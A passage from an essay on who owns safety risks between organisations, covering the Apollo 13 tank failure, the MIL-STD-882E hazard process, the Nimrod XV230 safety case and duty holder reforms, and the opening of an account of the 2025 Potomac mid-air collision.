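The two NASA managers leading the inquiry, one in Houston and one at Kennedy, did not know how long the heaters had been on or that the shelf had been dropped in 1968. Key staff at North American's Downey plant knew both. People exchanged much of the information by telephone, with no written follow-up, and some of it was wrong. For example, managers believed that another tank had been equally hard to empty, when it had probably emptied normally. Nobody at Houston, Kennedy or North American knew the switches' limits. The Review Board concluded that those involved would have replaced the tank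 if they had known the heaters had run for hours with failed switches.

The Apollo 13 engineers had nonetheless followed the rules, unlike the Mars Climate Orbiter navigators, who did not use the formal procedure for reporting problems. The engineers filed the discrepancy reports, obtained the required signatures and approved the new emptying method through the existing change control system. These procedures recorded what people did but did not require anyone to go back and check the switch rating.

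On 13 April, 55 hours and 53 minutes into the flight, the crew turned on the fans at Mission Control's request. The damaged wires short-circuited and set fire to their insulation. About 90 seconds later the tank failed, blowing a panel off the service module and causing a leak in the other oxygen tank. In a 1968 study of possible failures, the Apollo team had accepted the risk of a ruptured tank because it seemed unlikely and the spacecraft carried a second one. But the two tanks sat side by side, and the crew lost the oxygen in both.

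### Recommendations and the missing confirmation

Edgar Cortright, who chaired the investigation, told Congress that it had included nearly 100 separate tests, according to the House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *The Apollo 13 Accident* (1970). Several of the Review Board's nine recommendations concerned the equipment. It said NASA should remove exposed wiring and unsealed motors from the oxygen or otherwise prevent an electrical fire, test the modified tanks rigorously, and improve the warning systems. These changes would reduce the harm from a failed switch, whatever caused the failure. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 13 Mission Review* (1970) records that by 30 June NASA was presenting a modified oxygen system to senators.

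Two recommendations dealt with how the organisations worked together. When a critical subsystem malfunctioned shortly before launch, NASA was to review every earlier problem with that piece of equipment, including those already closed, and have an expert on the subsystem take full part in the decision. This would have brought up the dropped shelf, but it might not have revealed the switch problem, because the experts at NASA and North American did not know about it.

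The other recommendation, which addressed the cause more directly, was that the Houston centre should reassess all spacecraft subsystems and the engineering organisations responsible for them at the centre and its prime contractors. This was to ensure that those organisations understood and controlled the details of parts made by subcontractors and vendors. A review of that depth could have found a 30-volt switch on a 65-volt circuit. But it would find only the mismatches present at the time, and a later revision could create another. None of the nine recommendations made a particular person responsible for confirming that suppliers had acted on a changed specification.

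North American was in the best position to check that the change had reached every affected part. It had built the 65-volt equipment and written both versions of the tank specification, so it knew what had changed and why. It could have required Beech to list every part that the new voltage affected, with the new rating of each, and Beech could have required the same of Metals and Controls. North American could then have questioned a list that left out the switches. Instead, the companies specified the interface and North American changed the specification, but no one was responsible for confirming that the equipment on the other side had changed to match.

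## The US defence system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E

MIL-STD-882E sets out a process for finding mismatches like the one behind the Apollo 13 accident, recording them in a shared log and having a government official accept any risk that remains. It also describes separate hazard analyses for the parts of a system, the whole system and several systems that work together. A contractor must do those analyses only if its contract names them.

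### The eight elements

The Department of Defense divides the process into eight elements, which a programme normally follows in order, returning to earlier ones as the design changes.

The government's programme manager and the contractor first *document their approach*, including how they will pass safety requirements down to subcontractors and suppliers. They then *identify hazards* in the hardware, software, interfaces and how people will use the system, drawing on accident records from similar systems. For each hazard they *assess the risk*, which combines the severity of the possible mishap with its probability.

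Next they *identify possible controls*, in a fixed order of preference. In the case of the Apollo 13 heater switches, the best control would have eliminated the hazard, for example by running the ground equipment at 28 volts. The next best is a design change that makes the mishap less likely or less severe, such as weaker heaters. Engineered devices, such as a separate cut-off on the ground supply, come third, and warning devices, such as an alarm for a hot tank, come fourth. Procedures and training come last, and the Department says programmes should avoid relying on them alone when a mishap could be severe. The launch staff did not have even a written time limit on heating, which would have been a control of this weakest kind.

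The programme then *reduces the risk* by choosing and implementing controls, and *verifies* by test, analysis or inspection that they work. The appropriate authority *accepts the remaining risk*. Finally, the programme office *manages the risk for the rest of the system's life*. Its safety staff must learn of any change to the interfaces, users, hardware or software, for instance by taking part in change control. On Apollo, that rule would have given a safety engineer a reason to examine the 1965 voltage change, although they might still have missed the switches.

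Within the government, Department rules make the lead systems engineer, who works under the programme manager, responsible for applying this method (DeLuca and Vega, 2024, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*).

### Severity, probability and risk

The standard has four severity categories. A mishap belongs in a category if it meets any one of the criteria.

| Severity | Injury or illness | Environmental damage | Financial loss |
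|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible and significant | $10 million or more |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Reversible and significant | $1 million to under $10 million |
| 3 Marginal | At least one lost working day | Reversible and moderate | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4 Negligible | No lost working day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

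It also has six probability levels. The figures below are examples from an appendix, for programmes with enough data to use numbers. Each programme must decide what it is counting, such as mishaps per flight hour, per missile firing or over the life of one item.

| Probability | Example figure | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
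| B Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E Improbable | Less than 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| F Eliminated | Cannot occur | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated | Eliminated |

Engineers write the result as a code. For example, 1D means a Catastrophic mishap with a Remote probability, which is a Serious risk. A hazard that could kill someone stays at Medium risk or above unless the programme eliminates it, and training and warnings do not count as elimination.

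These thresholds suit expensive equipment better than a service with many small customers. The veterinary clinic's £3,000 loss would be Negligible, so the risk could never rise above Medium, however often the loss occurred. If the same timeout caused the same loss at 5,000 clinics, the total would be £15 million, but each clinic would still rate its own loss Negligible. Programmes can adjust the categories with formal approval, but someone would also have to assess the risk across all the clinics, and only a supplier that served them all could add up the losses.

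### Who accepts each level of risk

The contractor assesses the risk but cannot accept it on the government's behalf. Under the Department of Defense's acquisition rules, the higher the risk, the more senior the official who decides whether to accept it.

| Risk level | Who accepts it | Must the user representative concur? |
|---|---|---|
| High | The component acquisition executive, the head of acquisition for a military department or agency | Yes |
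| Serious | The programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes | Yes |
| Medium or Low | The programme manager | No |

The *user representative* speaks for the people who will operate the system. For a test, the representative is the command responsible for the people and equipment exposed to the risk. The representative takes part throughout the system's life and must be equal in rank to the official who accepts the risk. That official has an interest in keeping the programme on schedule, so the rule also involves someone responsible for the people in danger.

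A programme may need one risk acceptance for a flight test and another when the system enters service, because each applies to a particular version of the hardware and software. If later experience shows that a risk is higher than people thought, the appropriate authority has to decide again whether to accept it. The US rules assign these decisions to a post, whereas Britain appointed named duty holders after the loss of the Nimrod aircraft XV230.

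### The hazard tracking system

Programmes record all of this in a *hazard tracking system*, the US defence term for a hazard log. The contractor and the government must both have access to it. At a minimum, it records each hazard and its possible mishap, the risk assessments, the controls considered and chosen, the hazard's status, the evidence that the controls work and any risk acceptances.

If the contract includes Task 106, the log needs more detail. An entry for the Apollo heater switches might have looked like this.

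| Fields | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard, cause, effects and mishap | Switches rated for 30 volts may weld shut at 65 volts; heaters stay on and damage wiring; fire in the oxygen tank |
| System, subsystem, version, system mode and related requirements | Service module; oxygen tank; revised design; ground operations; tank specification of February 1965 |
| Initial, target and event risk codes | 1D at first assessment; 1E as the goal; 1C for emptying a tank with the heaters |
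| Controls and method of verification | Fit switches rated for 65 volts; warm one past 80°F with the ground supply connected |
| Status | Open |
| Person and organisation that must act | A named engineer at North American |
| Risk acceptance | Official's title and organisation, date, and location of the signed document |
| History | Every change to the entry |

Task 106 has one further field, for data on hazardous materials.

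The mandatory minimum leaves out the most important field for closing an ownership gap, the one naming the person who must act. That field appears only in two optional tasks, Task 106 and Task 101, which covers the overall hazard effort. A programme can therefore meet the basic requirements with a log that describes and rates every hazard but never records who is supposed to fix any of them. NASA's interface template similarly leaves out who checks compliance.

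### Analysing a part, a system and a group of systems

The standard has three analyses that differ mainly in where the analyst draws the boundary.

A *subsystem hazard analysis* (Task 204) examines one part of a system. The analyst looks for ways the part could fail, single failures that would disable it, timing errors and operator mistakes, and checks that its detailed specification includes the higher-level safety requirements. A *system hazard analysis* (Task 205) examines the combined design, including the interfaces between parts. It covers hazards that involve more than one part, such as two simultaneous failures, a common cause that disables both a device and its backup, or a change to one part that affects another. A *system-of-systems hazard analysis* (Task 209) looks for hazards that exist only because separate systems, each complete in itself, work together.

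The standard assigns all three to "the contractor". In practice, the firm that builds a part usually analyses it, because that firm has the drawings and failure data, and the prime contractor uses the results in its analysis of the whole system. A system of systems may have no prime contractor, in which case the government has to choose a firm and pay it to do the analysis.

A friendly-fire accident shows what each analysis can find. In April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Military aircraft carry a transponder, which answers an electronic query with a code identifying the aircraft as friendly. The Army crews did not know that the Air Force used a different code inside the no-fly zone, and their helicopters were sending the code for flights outside it. A second electronic check also failed, and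 investigators never established why. The fighter pilots then misidentified the helicopters by eye, and the crew of the Air Force radar plane controlling the area did not stop them. Redmond (2007) models the accident as an interface hazard in *A System of Systems Interface Hazard Analysis Technique*.

| Analysis | What it could find | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Subsystem: the transponder | A fault that stops it replying | A crew setting the wrong code |
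| System: the helicopter and its crew | A crew setting a code other than the one in its orders | Orders that differ from the Air Force's |
| System of systems: helicopters, fighters and radar plane | Two services using different codes in the same airspace | Most faults inside the transponder |

The last row shows a reason to do all three. An analyst studying several aircraft at once cannot examine every circuit and depends on the builders' own analyses for that detail.

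A contractor that finds a hazard in another firm's part gains no power to correct it. If a separate developer is writing the software, the contractor must obtain and use the developer's results at each stage. When the contractor finds a hazard that the developer needs to fix, it tells the programme manager, who can direct the developer. The clinic had no equivalent of the programme manager, since nobody could instruct both the wholesaler and the agent software's developer.

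Task 209 is less clear about duties. The contractor must trace each hazard to the interfaces, the data and the "stakeholder(s) associated with" it, but an associated stakeholder may not have agreed to do anything. The Department acknowledges in an appendix that it can be hard to tell who owns the overarching system, and that the owners of the separate systems probably have their own rules about acceptable risk.

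### From an integrating contractor to an integration plan

An earlier edition, MIL-STD-882C, dealt with this problem more directly. Under Task 103 of that edition, the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), the government could designate one firm as the integrating contractor and have it manage the safety work of the associate contractors. These firms held separate government contracts for other parts of the system. The integrating contractor wrote a safety plan covering all the contractors, examined the interfaces between their products and tried to resolve their disagreements. It referred those it could not resolve to the government.

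The next edition, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), removed the detailed tasks. Walker (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, attributes this to a defence purchasing reform that favoured telling contractors what to achieve and letting them decide how. Government and industry later asked for the tasks back, and the 2012 edition restored them, but Task 103 became a general hazard management plan.

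Integrating the contractors' work is now one part of that plan and of the similar system safety plan in Task 102. The contractor describes how it will define each firm's role, set up joint working groups, divide the work of installing controls and handle safety issues between firms, but only "to the extent covered in the contract". The list is thorough, but one contractor's plan does not bind another that has not signed it, so the government still has to put matching duties in the other firms' contracts or have the firms sign an associate contractor agreement.

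### Software control categories

For software, the Department considers not only severity and probability but also how much control the software has and whether a person or an independent safeguard could intervene. It combines this assessment of control with the severity of the possible mishap to assign a *software criticality index* from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most work.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
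|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment with no planned way for anyone or anything to step in safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | Controls the equipment but leaves time for independent safeguards to act, or tells an operator to act immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something or someone else must complete, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
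| 4 Influential | Gives an operator information for a decision, but the operator need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous equipment and supplies no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. At index 2 it can omit the code analysis, and at index 3 it can also omit the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires no further safety work.

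If a programme skips the work for index 1, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager then has to decide whether to pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of a High risk. For indexes 2, 3 and 4, the levels are Serious, Medium and Low. This rule prevents a programme from treating untested software as safe just because nobody has found anything wrong with it.

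The category depends on how the software is deployed, so a supplier often cannot assign it alone. The categories refer to equipment, but the same idea applies to an agent that places orders. A model would fall roughly into category 3 if a person had to approve every order, and closer to category 1 if it ordered overnight without approval. The model provider may not know which arrangement a customer has chosen. The clinic might have claimed category 3 because it had an approval rule, though the rule did not cover the orders that caused the loss.

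### Criticisms and replies

One criticism is that most of the standard is optional. If a contract requires MIL-STD-882E but names no tasks, the contractor is bound only by the definitions and the eight-element process. Each further task must be listed in the contract by number, so a programme that omits Task 205 has not ordered a system hazard analysis. The argument for this flexibility is cost, since a small programme may not need every task, and the Department advises programmes to rank the tasks and estimate the effort each requires. The mandatory process requires a search for hazards at interfaces but does not specify how deep it must go, and the customer has to choose which tasks to buy before anyone has done the analysis that would show which were needed.

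*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (LaRue and Ruiz, 2025) makes a related complaint, that MIL-STD-882E gives little guidance on which controls or analyses each level of risk calls for. It suggests borrowing more specific measures from ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard for electrical and electronic systems, although the two standards' risk levels do not correspond directly.

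Another criticism is that failure probabilities are hard to estimate for software. Engineers can measure a valve's failure rate on thousands of similar valves, but most software is written for one application. The Department concedes that estimating the probability that a software function will fail is "difficult at best" and that historical data cannot supply it. Its answer is the criticality index, which determines how much checking to do, but somebody must still turn the results of that checking into a level of risk for an official to accept.

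An appendix offers a way to do this by counting safeguards. When a software defect could contribute to a Catastrophic or Critical mishap, the risk is High if the defect would leave no independent safeguards in place, Serious if it would leave one, Medium if two and Low if three. Counting is easier than guessing a probability, but it works only if the safeguards are independent and apply to the hazard. The clinic's approval limit, for example, would have looked like a safeguard in such a count.

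Redmond argued in 2007 that existing methods were inadequate for the size and complexity of systems of systems. His technique represents each system by its inputs, its outputs and the mishaps it could cause, then traces how an output from one system could lead to a mishap in another. He tried it on the US ballistic missile defence system, which links radars, ships and interceptors. NASA engineers have made a similar objection about distributed systems, in which one function depends on several subsystems. If each team analyses only its own subsystem, nobody may see the whole hazard. NASA therefore uses *integrated hazard analysis*, which follows the causes and controls of a hazard through every part that contributes to it.

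Task 209, which the Department added in 2012, partly meets the objection. It specifies the right result but not a method for finding the hazards, so its value depends on the method the contractor chooses. One option is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which covers unsafe control actions as well as failed parts.

### The 2023 change and the planned revision

The current text is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which incorporates Change 1, issued on 27 September 2023. The Department of Defense made the change to reduce harm to civilians in military operations. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists two main additions. The standard now defines civilian harm, and it includes requirements for reducing that harm among those a programme must identify and pass on to its suppliers. The other changes Hales lists are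 minor, and none alters how contractors divide responsibility for interface hazards.

A larger revision has been under discussion since 2021, when the Department set up a working group to decide whether to revise the standard, cancel it or replace it with a non-government standard. Federal agencies must use non-government standards where practical. The group identified 31 candidates and found only one worth evaluating in full, GEIA-STD-0010 from the engineering body SAE International. It rejected that standard in December 2022. According to Hales, the SAE standard lacked a mandatory risk matrix, contractually binding wording, enough detail on hazard tracking and a requirement that an authority accept a risk before people are exposed to it.

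DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that a technical team had found and prioritised 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. The working group had scheduled six meetings to review the list and was still preparing to ask standards bodies whether they could write a suitable replacement. If the Department decides to keep its own standard, the Air Force will prepare a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, in stages and then decide what to leave for 882G.

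## Nimrod XV230 and the appointment of named duty holders

Under MIL-STD-882E, an official who accepts a risk relies on other people's description of it, which may be wrong. Between 2001 and 2005, the British Ministry of Defence and two companies worked on a safety assessment of the RAF's Nimrod patrol aircraft. The assessment eventually classed a catastrophic fire hazard as tolerable. On 2 September 2006 a fire destroyed Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board.

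The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to investigate the wider causes. After his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Britain set up a military aviation regulator independent of the people who bought and flew the aircraft. It also appointed *duty holders*, named people who are personally accountable for the risk to life in the flying they control and who can stop that flying.

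### How fuel could reach a hot duct

The fire began in a *dry bay*, a compartment that should contain no fuel, next to a fuel tank. The Review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, attributes the fire to three design decisions. In about 1969 Hawker Siddeley fitted a duct that carried hot air through the bay. In about 1979 British Aerospace added a cooling system that drew on the duct, so the duct was routinely hot in flight, not only while the engines were starting. In about 1989 British Aerospace fitted permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment. During refuelling, fuel could spill from an overflow valve just ahead of the bay, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in through joints and seals. Both manufacturers later became part of BAE Systems.

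In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the pipes could reach 400 degrees. The crew could not get to that part of the aircraft in flight, and it had no automatic fire suppression. They had little time, according to *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, an account by the safety consultancy Aerossurance. The first fire and smoke warnings came 11 minutes after XV230 had refuelled from a tanker. The crew turned towards Kandahar and began to descend, but radio contact ended five minutes after the first warning. Shortly afterwards, a Harrier pilot flying above them reported that the Nimrod had exploded.

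Most of the wreckage disappeared before investigators could examine it, so nobody can be sure where the fuel came from. The RAF's Board of Inquiry thought an overflow during refuelling and a leak from a pipe coupling equally likely. Haddon-Cave had new evidence and judged the overflow more likely, with a coupling leak second. The difference matters little to who should have controlled the hazard, because in both cases fuel reached the same duct in the same bay.

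If the fuel did come from the overflow, every part may have been working as designed, with the valve releasing excess fuel and the duct carrying hot air. An engineer who examined only the valve or only the duct would then have found nothing wrong. The new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, considers it at least as likely as not that nothing failed, according to its manual on safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*.

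### Three organisations and one safety case

A *safety case* is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. British regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. The Nimrod safety case cost about £400,000 and took four years to complete.

BAE Systems carried out the first two phases, identifying and assessing the hazards. The ministry's Nimrod project team managed the work and carried out the third phase, deciding what to do about the remaining hazards. QinetiQ, a defence research company, was the independent adviser.

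BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlapped, and the fatal hazard, H73, was in both. Many of the open entries contained only a vague recommendation for further work. A hazard log should show which questions are unanswered, so leaving hazards unresolved was not in itself a failure. But Haddon-Cave found that at the 2004 handover meetings BAE gave its customer the misleading impression that it had finished the task properly, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved.

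The other two organisations could have found out by reading BAE's reports. QinetiQ sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical meeting, asked no intelligent questions and signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The project team also signed off without reading them carefully. Haddon-Cave said in a 2017 speech that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session.

| Organisation | Its job | What it did | Whose work it relied on |
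|---|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Identify and assess the hazards | Presented the work as finished | The project team's, to resolve what was left |
| QinetiQ | Give independent advice | Signed off reports it had not read | BAE's |
| Project team | Manage the work and deal with remaining risks | Signed off reports it had not read carefully | BAE's, with QinetiQ as a check |

The safety case nominally passed two reviews after BAE finished with it, but neither reviewer had checked BAE's work. The project team never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case, and QinetiQ never clarified its own role. The team could therefore believe it had bought an independent audit while QinetiQ did much less.

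In the third phase the project team had to settle the open hazards, and it classed H73 as "Tolerable". According to the trade news site Army Technology, the team's leader, George Baber, later gave evidence that the team had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action. The US standard has the same weakness, since a programme manager can accept the risk of a Catastrophic mishap without senior approval if assessors rate it Improbable. Underestimating the probability therefore also keeps the decision away from senior officials, who might have questioned it.

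### Errors that the crews could have corrected

The safety case contained statements about H73 that were simply untrue. The Military Aviation Authority now uses them as teaching examples.

| Statement in the safety case | The actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
| The duct was in use only during engine start | It was routinely in use throughout flight |
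| Insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some sections of duct had none, and in some areas it was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988, and by 2006 operational aircraft had about one a fortnight |

The error about fire suppression probably did the most harm, because anyone who believed it had a good reason to worry less about the others. Each error concerned the aircraft as the RAF flew and maintained it, which its crews and mechanics at RAF Kinloss in Scotland knew better than an engineer working from design documents. Nobody at Kinloss took part in the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. The complete document was accessible from one computer terminal, at a BAE site in Chadderton, near Manchester.

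Haddon-Cave's explanation for this carelessness is that everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. On that assumption, the safety case only recorded what people already knew, so they had little reason to read it closely. The Apollo engineers drew similar comfort from oxygen tanks that had worked on every earlier crewed flight. The Nimrod's record was less reassuring than it looked, since refuelling had spilled fuel from the same valve before. In November 2004, before the project team had completed the safety case, the hot duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

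He also concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. It would very probably have identified the hazard, because anyone inspecting the bay for hazards could have seen the fuel and the hot duct. But preventing the fire would also have required a decision to modify the aircraft or restrict how crews used it, when the ministry was short of money and its replacement for the Nimrod was late. As the regulator's manual states, a safety case reduces risk only if somebody acts on its findings.

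Other industries had already run into the same problems. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard that companies relied too much on outside consultants, and that auditors checked paperwork but not what happened in practice. In a 2008 article, Tim Kelly of the University of York warned against writing in a safety case that every hazard is under control while citing a hazard log that shows otherwise. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but change their purpose. He proposed calling them "Risk Cases", because people who write a document to show that an aircraft is safe tend to conclude that it is.

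### Blame, money and the replies

Haddon-Cave held BAE and the project team each substantially responsible for the failed safety case, and QinetiQ partly responsible. He criticised three managers at BAE, three members of the project team and two managers at QinetiQ. He wrote that BAE's work was rushed and badly managed, and that its conduct at the handover raised questions about the company's ethics. He said the project team had "outsourced its thinking", given the job to a relatively junior person with too little supervision, and failed to follow its own safety plan. He called QinetiQ's approach lax and compliant.

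He thought individual failings were only part of the explanation. The Nimrod Review's chapter on the ministry, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, describes years of reorganisation after a 1998 defence review. The logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years. The ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF, stopped full airworthiness audits and removed a senior tier from the chain that delegated responsibility for airworthiness. Baber, who was immediately below that tier, said he felt "abandoned" when it was removed. A former senior officer said that by 2004 you had to be on top of your budget to get ahead, whereas before you had to be on top of airworthiness.

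An internal review team had warned in 1998 that the Nimrod force had too few people for its work. The warning was dismissed in the notes of a meeting that September as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave heard many of the same concerns at Kinloss ten years later. He also criticised two former heads of the logistics organisation by name. But he rejected a coroner's remark that the ministry had been "cavalier" about safety, because he thought the fault lay in its structure, culture and procedures rather than indifference.

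The Ministry of Defence accepted blame, and in its *MOD responds to publication of Nimrod review* (2009) the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised again for its mistakes and those of the RAF. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failing to apply its own procedures and apologised unreservedly. But it also said that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That is true of the fuel source, but it does not answer the criticism of the safety case, whose faults are visible in the documents. QinetiQ asked for time to study the report and said it would seek to learn from it. Haddon-Cave had found BAE much less receptive during his review, and a press report archived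 as News Sniffer's *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict* quotes him calling it "a company in denial".

### A separate regulator and a new owner for the safety case

Haddon-Cave made 90 recommendations. In December 2009 Ainsworth told Parliament how the government would carry them out. His statement covered a new aviation authority, airworthiness management and the ministry's relationship with industry (summarised in UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009)). The Military Aviation Authority began work in April 2010 and issued its rules in August 2011. It writes the safety regulations for military flying and checks that people follow them. It neither buys nor flies aircraft, so it has no savings target or mission that a safety objection would delay.

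Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator to own a single short risk case for each type of aircraft. Under the current rules the operator owns it, and it is still called a safety case. This is probably better, because a regulator that owned the document would be inspecting its own work. The ministry did adopt his more important point, that a manufacturer or consultant should not own the argument that an aircraft is safe.

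### How the duty holder chain works

The chain has three levels. A *senior duty holder* heads the service, an *operating duty holder* is usually a senior commander responsible for a group of aircraft fleets, and a *delivery duty holder* is typically the commander of an air station. Under the Military Aviation Authority's *Regulatory Article 1020*, last updated in November 2024, the operating duty holder owns the safety case, and the other two own their contributions to it.

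The operating duty holder must confirm that the risk to life is tolerable, given the purpose of the flying, and *as low as reasonably practicable*, meaning that any further reduction would take effort out of all proportion to the benefit. If either condition is not met, a duty holder can refer the risk upwards or stop the flying. On the Nimrod, the project team made the equivalent judgement about H73, and no commander of the crews had to formally endorse it.

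Ownership of the safety case changes hands during an aircraft's life, and the rules name an owner for each stage.

| Stage | Owner of the safety case | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and purchase | The official responsible for the programme | Reviews and endorses it |
| Test flying | The duty holder or accountable manager for the tests | Reviews and formally accepts it |
| Service | The operating duty holder | Reviews and formally accepts it |

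A civilian company that flies military aircraft has an *accountable manager* in place of a duty holder. The programme official must hand over the safety case early enough for the operating duty holder to order more tests before the aircraft enters service. The duty holder then reports on it every year. The owner of the safety case must also define which version of the aircraft it covers, how crews will use the aircraft and where. If a new use falls outside that definition, someone must re-examine the safety case. A rule like this would have given the Nimrod team a reason to ask when the duct was in use.

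The provision most relevant to organisations that share a system covers aircraft that pass between them. When a contractor flies an RAF aircraft to test it after maintenance, the contractor's accountable manager owns a separate safety case for those flights. Each safety case depends partly on the other organisation's work, so both must describe the interface between the two organisations, list the evidence the other organisation supplies and set up a way to report any weakness in that evidence. The Military Aviation Authority also wants the people who supply evidence to know that they own it and to speak up when it no longer holds. At Kinloss, a mechanic who repaired fuel leaks had no way of knowing that a safety case depended on leaks being rare.

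The safety case also needs independent assurance. The regulator lets the owner choose who provides it, as long as that person is not unduly influenced by commercial interests, colleagues or rank. This requirement addresses concerns about QinetiQ's independence better than concerns about its diligence, because an independent reviewer can still sign off a safety case without reading it. The regulator's own review is a further safeguard.

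### Limits of the model and evidence of its effect

A duty holder can ground an aircraft but cannot redesign it. The Military Aviation Authority's *Notification of Authorized Amendment (MAA-NAA-15/26)* (2015) changed the rule to make duty holders more accountable for safe operation than for airworthiness or maintenance, because they have "no authority over the standards" in those areas. A separate official, the type airworthiness authority, is accountable for the soundness of the design. In 2017 the Military Aviation Authority defined the duty holder's role in keeping individual aircraft airworthy and the support that the type airworthiness authority must provide.

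The Nimrod had a design flaw that became dangerous because of how crews used the aircraft, so the hazard would fall on the boundary between the two roles. A duty holder would have learned of it only if the airworthiness staff had found it and passed it on, or if crews had reported the spilled fuel and someone had connected it with the duct. In 2023 the Military Aviation Authority found that it had issued guidance for the organisations that support duty holders but none for those that support accountable managers, and it added a rule to cover them.

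Naming a person is also not enough. Baber was a named officer with delegated responsibility for the Nimrod's airworthiness, but people described his job to Haddon-Cave as "awesome", and he had savings to deliver and too little supervision. The duty holder system differs because it gives the decision to a commander of the people at risk, who also has the power to stop the activity. It still depends on good information. If the veterinary clinic had named its nurse as the owner of duplicate orders, she would still have known nothing about the 30-second timeout.

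There is little evidence that the reforms have made flying safer. In an article commemorating the 20th anniversary of the loss, Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's purchasing organisation, credited the Review with far-reaching improvements in aviation safety and governance. But it is part of the ministry that the Review criticised, and the article does not measure accident rates.

The consultancy Aerossurance is more sceptical. In 2016 the RAF grounded its Sentry radar aircraft after a routine inspection found serious electrical faults. At an engineering seminar the next year, speakers discussed poor wiring maintenance and the continued use of a type of insulation blanket that had fed a fatal airliner fire in 1998. Aerossurance said this raised doubts about progress since 2006, although it praised the action taken by a new type airworthiness authority. It later described the loss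 of an RAF F-35B fighter as another organisational accident.

The Sentry grounding can also be read in the reforms' favour. An ageing fleet had again developed a fire hazard in service, which Haddon-Cave's recommendations on old aircraft were supposed to prevent. But this time the RAF found the hazard in an inspection and stopped flying before anyone died.

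## The 2025 Washington mid-air collision between an airliner and an Army helicopter

The RAF could appoint duty holders for the Nimrod because it commanded the crews who flew it. On the evening of 29 January 2025, an airliner and a US Army helicopter collided near Washington in airspace that neither operator controlled. The airline and the Army had no contract with each other, and no commander had authority over both.

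PSA Airlines was flying the airliner, a regional jet, from Wichita to Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport as American Airlines flight 5342. The Army crew was flying the helicopter, a Black Hawk, for a pilot's annual evaluation with night-vision goggles. The two aircraft collided over the Potomac River at 278 feet (85 m), killing all 67 people on board. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, called it the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001.

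### A helicopter route beneath an approach path

Most airliners arriving from the south fly straight towards runway 1, the airport's longest, which points north. When controllers need more room between arrivals, they ask some crews to circle to runway 33 and approach it from the southeast, across the river. In the year before the accident, 5–7% of northbound arrivals landed there. Helicopter Route 4 followed the river's east bank, so it crossed the approach to runway 33.

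The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which both regulates US civil aviation and runs air traffic control, had drawn the route and set its ceiling at 200 feet (61 m). The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), calculates that a helicopter at that ceiling over the east bank would have been about 75 feet (23 m) below an airliner on the standard descent path. The gap narrowed farther out over the water, and the route set no limit on how far out a helicopter could fly.

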